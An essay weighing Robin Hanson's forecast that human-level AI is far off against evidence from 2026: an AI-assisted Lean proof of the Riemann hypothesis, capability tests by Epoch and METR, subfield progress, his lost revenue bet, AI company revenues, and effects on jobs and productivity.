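On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

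According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered his work with Claude, starting with an easier version of the setting and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says that Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the idea that current kinds of AI systems can only imitate routine work. As with Perelman's proof, experts could not tell how close it was. Researchers surveyed in 2024 had typically expected such a result decades later.

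Three days before that announcement, the research group Epoch AI published a test with much less favourable results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work, and people graded the output against what Epoch expects of its employees. No model met the standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

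The same generation of models can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fall short at an office job, partly because a computer can check a proof. Developers can reward a model automatically for each correct solution, and the model can discard its own failures, however many there are. Nobody has a program that checks whether a report emphasises the right finding. METR's latest results show a similar divide. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the exponential trend continued where success is easy to check. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical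 arguments.

This is reasonable support for Hanson's view that real work includes many messy details that a simplified test leaves out, but weaker support for a delay of a century. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap is a little over five doublings, or two to three years of progress at the rates of 2025 and earlier. It implies a longer delay only if progress on real work is also much slower. Naam thinks it is, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied, but four months is a short record. Models are also improving at judgment. METR rates Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing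 evaluations, while the models of a year earlier were clearly below it.

### The surveyed subfields in 2026

Hanson's fraction survey can now serve as a set of forecasts. The third column shows how far each respondent's subfield would have come by the end of 2026, counting from the same start, if it had kept the speed the respondent described.

| Subfield and respondent | Distance covered when asked | Expected by the end of 2026 | Compared with the record |
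|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 33% | Far too low |
| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 15% | Far too low |
| Analogy (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 8.5% | Too low |
| Knowledge representation (Shanahan, 2012) | 10% | 17% | Depends on the definition |
| Explanation (Husfeldt, 2017) | Under 0.5% | Under 0.75% | Too low, but progress is uneven |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | Under 1.6% | Probably too low |

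Progress in language departs most clearly from the pattern Hanson expected. In 2014 Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had become usable over twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. People now use language models mainly to answer difficult questions. It would be hard to argue that these models have covered only 15% or even 33% of the distance to human ability.

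Language models have also improved a lot at **analogy**, though there is more disagreement about what their scores mean. GPT-3 answered 65% of a set of analogy questions from an old US college entrance exam correctly, compared with 57% for the average applicant. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then gave GPT models letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet. People did well and the models did much worse, which suggested that the models relied on familiar patterns. Mitchell is the researcher who gave Hanson the 5% estimate. Later that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI, where GPT-4o had scored about 5%. ARC-AGI is a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples.

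In **knowledge representation**, the answer depends on whether one judges the field by its methods or its purpose. Researchers in the 1990s wanted to write down facts and rules in a formal language that a machine could reason with. Language models mostly bypassed this programme by learning from ordinary text. Much of this progress might not count under the older definition of the field, which Hanson's question called for, though it achieved much of the field's purpose. The Riemann proof revives the old ambition, because it is an enormous body of formal knowledge that a machine largely wrote.

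That proof is also the best example of what is still missing in **explanation**. Language models explain established subjects well. But Romero (2026) recounts in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why. Husfeldt's "less than 0.5%" still looks too pessimistic for explanation in general, though much less so for explaining what a machine has discovered on its own.

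Hanson's view holds up best in robotic grasping, although the field has progressed. Mahler and colleagues (2019) built a robot that emptied bins of up to 25 unfamiliar objects with over 95% reliability, at more than 300 picks an hour. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, although they made mistakes in planning and movement. Dollar had noticed acceleration by 2014, so even he might not have endorsed the constant-speed figure. But picking objects out of a bin is a small part of what a hand does, and none of these results comes close to the ability Hanson pointed to in cockroaches and bees, which is managing a whole body in a world full of obstacles.

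His remark about learning and environments may explain the difference. People had already written down a great deal of what they know, and language models could learn from it. No comparable record exists of what hands feel and do, so developers have to collect that data with robots or simulate it. If they can do so cheaply, the methods that worked for language may work here too. Otherwise, machines could take much longer to become capable of physical work than of office work, and Hanson's definition of human-level AI includes both.

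## Revenue, jobs and growth as tests of the forecast

Hanson preferred to judge AI by what people pay for it. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, he ranked measures of progress by how close they come to the event people care about. A demonstration is an early, indirect sign, and if enthusiasts are right about what it means, more direct signs should follow. The most direct sign of human-level AI would be a change in who gets paid, since most of the world's income still goes to people, mainly for the use of their minds. He estimated when that change would come with the same constant-speed calculation he used in his fraction survey, so the estimate has the same weakness.

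He also named signs that should appear earlier. Investors who expected a break from the trend would bid up the firms likely to profit from it. Customers would pay for the new systems. Employers would automate jobs faster or start automating different kinds of jobs. The podcast came out six days before ChatGPT, and he did not think then that any of these signs pointed to a revolution.

### Twenty years of job ratings

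Hanson had studied job automation with Keller Scholl of the Pardee RAND Graduate School. Their paper, *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), used 1,505 expert reports on 832 types of job from 1999 to 2019. The reports came from O*NET, a database of US occupations that includes ratings of how automated each job is, from one to five. Scholl and Hanson expected that if a new kind of automation was spreading, the ratings would rise, or different features of jobs would start to predict which ones were automated.

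They found neither. The 25 most useful job features explained about 55% of the variation in automation. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained about 15%, and added little to the 25 features. The best single predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, according to Overcoming Bias' *Automation*, which fits a factory line much better than a neural network. The best predictors did not change in twenty years. When a job became more automated, its pay and employment did not tend to change either. Only the jobs themselves changed, becoming suitable enough for automation to raise the expected rating by about a third of a standard deviation. Hanson suggested in Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* that this happened because machines had taken over neighbouring tasks.

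A 2022 article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, using different data, similarly found little sign that job losses had accelerated since 1999 in occupations that other writers had cited as threatened.

The ratings have a serious weakness, which Scholl and Hanson acknowledged. If experts expected more of a "highly automated" job in 2019 than in 1999, automation may have risen greatly while the ratings stayed flat. The study also had fewer than two reports per occupation on average, so it could easily have missed effects on pay. As Hanson told AI Impacts, most automation in the data has nothing to do with AI research.

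The study is good evidence that deep learning had not transformed American work by 2019. Its abstract also suggests that workers "have little to fear" if an automation revolution does come. That does not follow, because past machines took over parts of jobs, and their record cannot show what happens when a machine can do a whole job. In May 2025 Hanson added that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had changed little, but most of those years came before AI agents could do long tasks.

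### The bet with Alex Tabarrok

Hanson bet Alex Tabarrok, a fellow economist at George Mason, that the GPT line of language models would generate less than $1 billion in customer revenue before 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*. In the podcast, Hanson remembered the bet's length as "10 years, I guess", and said forecasters put his chances at about 50-50. By January 2025, the 360 people who had forecast on Metaculus gave him a 0.1% chance.

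The table shows OpenAI's revenue run rate, meaning its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year.

| Date | Run rate |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1 billion |
| February 2024 | $2 billion |
| August 2025 | $13 billion |
| August 2026 | Over $40 billion |
| November 2026 | About $50 billion |

The first two figures come from reports that the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner cited, as quoted in the prediction-market question *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B*. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, give the next two, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the last. Even if growth had stopped in February 2024, OpenAI would have earned about $2.3 billion between August 2023 and the end of 2024, passing $1 billion around the end of April 2024. Hanson therefore lost the bet at least eight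 months before the deadline. Metaculus still listed the question as awaiting resolution in January 2025. It does not give the stakes or odds, and it is unclear whether Hanson has conceded or paid.

The bet was about commercial traction, which Hanson had called the most straightforward sign that a new technology was about to cause a big change. He misjudged how soon people would pay, although many forecasters were just as unsure. The result is little direct evidence about his median of 2150, because a program can earn billions by helping workers without being able to replace them. Hanson also said at the time that $1 billion is tiny in the world economy, so winning would not have shown much either. But the result does remove one of his reasons for thinking this boom was like the others, which was its lack of traction.

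### AI's share of income

Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI, reporting a revenue run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Together the two companies take in about $131 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output of about $120 trillion. The sum is approximate because the companies count revenue differently, as Pritchard (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports*. It also leaves out other sellers of AI.

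Hanson had called AI's share of income tiny and slow to rise. It is still tiny but no longer slow to rise. You and Bye report that the two companies' combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and went from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They consider it extremely rare for a technology company with over $1 billion in revenue to more than double its revenue in a year. This revenue growth is the strongest economic evidence of a break from the trend.

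It is much harder to predict where this growth will lead. Human workers receive about half of world output, around 460 times the two companies' revenue. If AI revenue kept quadrupling every year, it would match workers' income in under five years, but no company grows like that for long. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data showing that fast-growing software companies' growth rates tend to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If AI revenue growth started at 300% a year and fell by a third with each doubling, revenue would match workers' present income in about 19 years. If growth fell by half each time, this would take about 110 years. Growth in the rest of the economy would lengthen both estimates. The revenue record can therefore support either Hanson or his critics, depending on how quickly growth slows.

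Revenue growth has already slowed somewhat. Earlier in 2026, Wiblin put Anthropic's growth at an annualised 8,400%. From the end of July to the end of October, the company's revenue run rate rose from a reported $65 billion to $81 billion, or about 140% annualised. OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that earlier figures for OpenAI had been far too high, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about any single figure.

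Income also understates how much work machines do if that work is cheap. Suppose people and machines each did half of all work, and machine work cost a tenth as much. Only 9% of the income would then go to machines. Competition between AI companies could lower prices and keep Hanson's preferred measure low well after most people would say the change had come.

### Share prices and investment

In 2022 Hanson observed that technology shares had risen less dramatically over the previous decade than in the dot-com boom. He would have taken a rise on that scale as a sign that investors expected a real break. But he counts the 1990s as a false alarm, so a large rise would show only that investors were excited.

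He later treated high share prices as part of the cycle. *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, published on Overcoming Bias around spring 2025, lists four times since 1900 when share prices and enthusiasm for automation boomed together. He dated the ends of the stock booms to roughly 1929, 1973, 2000 and "soon".

A commenter on Overcoming Bias noted that investors then valued OpenAI at $300 billion and all other private AI companies at perhaps $200 billion. The commenter thought this suggested that investors expected AI to be important but did not expect an industrial revolution within ten years. A crash would fit Hanson's account of the cycle but would not show when human-level AI will arrive. The Nasdaq, an index heavy in technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value after 2000, but the internet kept spreading.

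Sales have not collapsed so far. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus describe a wager, at five-to-one odds, on a crash by the end of 2026. A crash requires two of three conditions. One is annual revenue below $1.6 billion for OpenAI in 2025 or 2026, and another is revenue below $400 million for Anthropic. Both companies' revenues are far enough above these levels that the bet on a crash has effectively lost.

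The risk is in how much the companies have promised to spend. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, of which it expects to incur about half by the end of 2030. That is eleven years of revenue at October's rate. Such commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly. If it doesn't, the boom could end much as Hanson predicts.

Bond investors seem to expect less from AI than AI companies do. The economist Noah Smith asks why real interest rates have not soared if AI is about to bring growth of 20% a year, since people who expected to be so much richer would borrow against that future income now. His argument supports Hanson against anyone who expects explosive growth within a few years, but it is weaker evidence about the 2040s.

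### Jobs, pay and growth

So far AI has had little visible effect on total employment, as most of the forecasters whose record Todd checked had expected. But there are signs that it has affected young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the most exposed jobs had held steady or grown.

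If AI were starting to replace workers, it might well begin with beginners in a few office jobs, and an average over 832 occupations could easily hide the effect. The decline among young workers is consistent with this, but interest rates rose and technology firms cut back in the same years, so AI may explain only part of it. Even if AI explains the whole decline, it is still far from replacing most paid work.

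Fast growth alone would not distinguish this boom from earlier ones. The first estimate of US growth in the third quarter of 2025 was an annual rate of 4.3%, but the economy grew about as fast in the late 1990s. Building data centres also adds to output whether or not the AI inside them proves useful. Productivity, or output per hour, is a better test of usefulness. It rose by about 3% a year during the dot-com boom, so it would have to rise faster than that for AI to stand out from an ordinary boom. Brynjolfsson credits AI with a productivity boom in 2025, but Smith thinks nobody knows yet whether that is right.

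Workers' share of income is closer to what Hanson told people to watch. Employee pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income. That share has drifted down since about 1970, long before language models, and the money has not gone mainly to AI companies. Even if all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue came from Americans, it would equal only about 0.4% of US output.

### How long adoption takes

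Hanson thinks revenue has moved so much further than productivity or employment because AI is a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use and that leads to further inventions. Earlier examples, such as steam, electricity and personal computers, each took decades to have a large effect because firms had to reorganise their work and buy complementary equipment. He was not impressed that millions of people were paying about $10 a month for a language model, and wanted to see noticeable effects on economic growth or on the share of people in work.

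Many others expect a delay. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI is a major technology but that the transformation will take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines their argument. The Carnegie Endowment groups them with the economist Daron Acemoglu as "the patient". It contrasts them with "the alarmed", such as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who expect AI to do many work tasks reliably within five to ten years and doubt that enough new jobs will appear. The management researcher Andrew McAfee expects faster adoption than in the past, because AI spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replied that adding economic value takes much more than that, and that many firms had found it hard.

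Slow adoption makes economic data a weaker test of Hanson's forecast. If a capable technology takes decades to affect growth and employment, we would expect both to look normal in 2026 whether human-level AI is 15 or 150 years away. Hanson cannot explain the normal statistics by slow adoption and also treat them as strong evidence that human-level AI is far off.

In 2019 it bothered Hanson that researchers expected computers to be able to do nearly everything long before most people lost their jobs. "If computers can do everything cheaper, then they will, right?" he asked AI Impacts. He took the gap between the two dates as a sign that the earlier one was unreliable. But slow adoption is a good reason for such a gap, and by 2025 he was making that argument himself.

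Human-level AI might also shorten the delay, because it could do much of the reorganising. When a reader raised this in the comments on Overcoming Bias, Hanson appears to have replied that AIs "aren't remotely up to the task of reorg work anytime soon". That may be true of today's models, but a system that could not reorganise a firm would not meet his definition of human-level AI. Adoption is also likely to be quickest inside the companies that build the models. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question. If AI mainly speeds up AI research at first, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests, its abilities could advance a long way before national statistics show much effect.

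In the same comments, another reader suggested betting on unemployment or AI's economic impact at the end of the decade. The reply, again apparently Hanson's, was that he would bet on both staying near their usual ranges. He may well be right, but so far many people who expect human-level AI in the 2040s could make the same bet.
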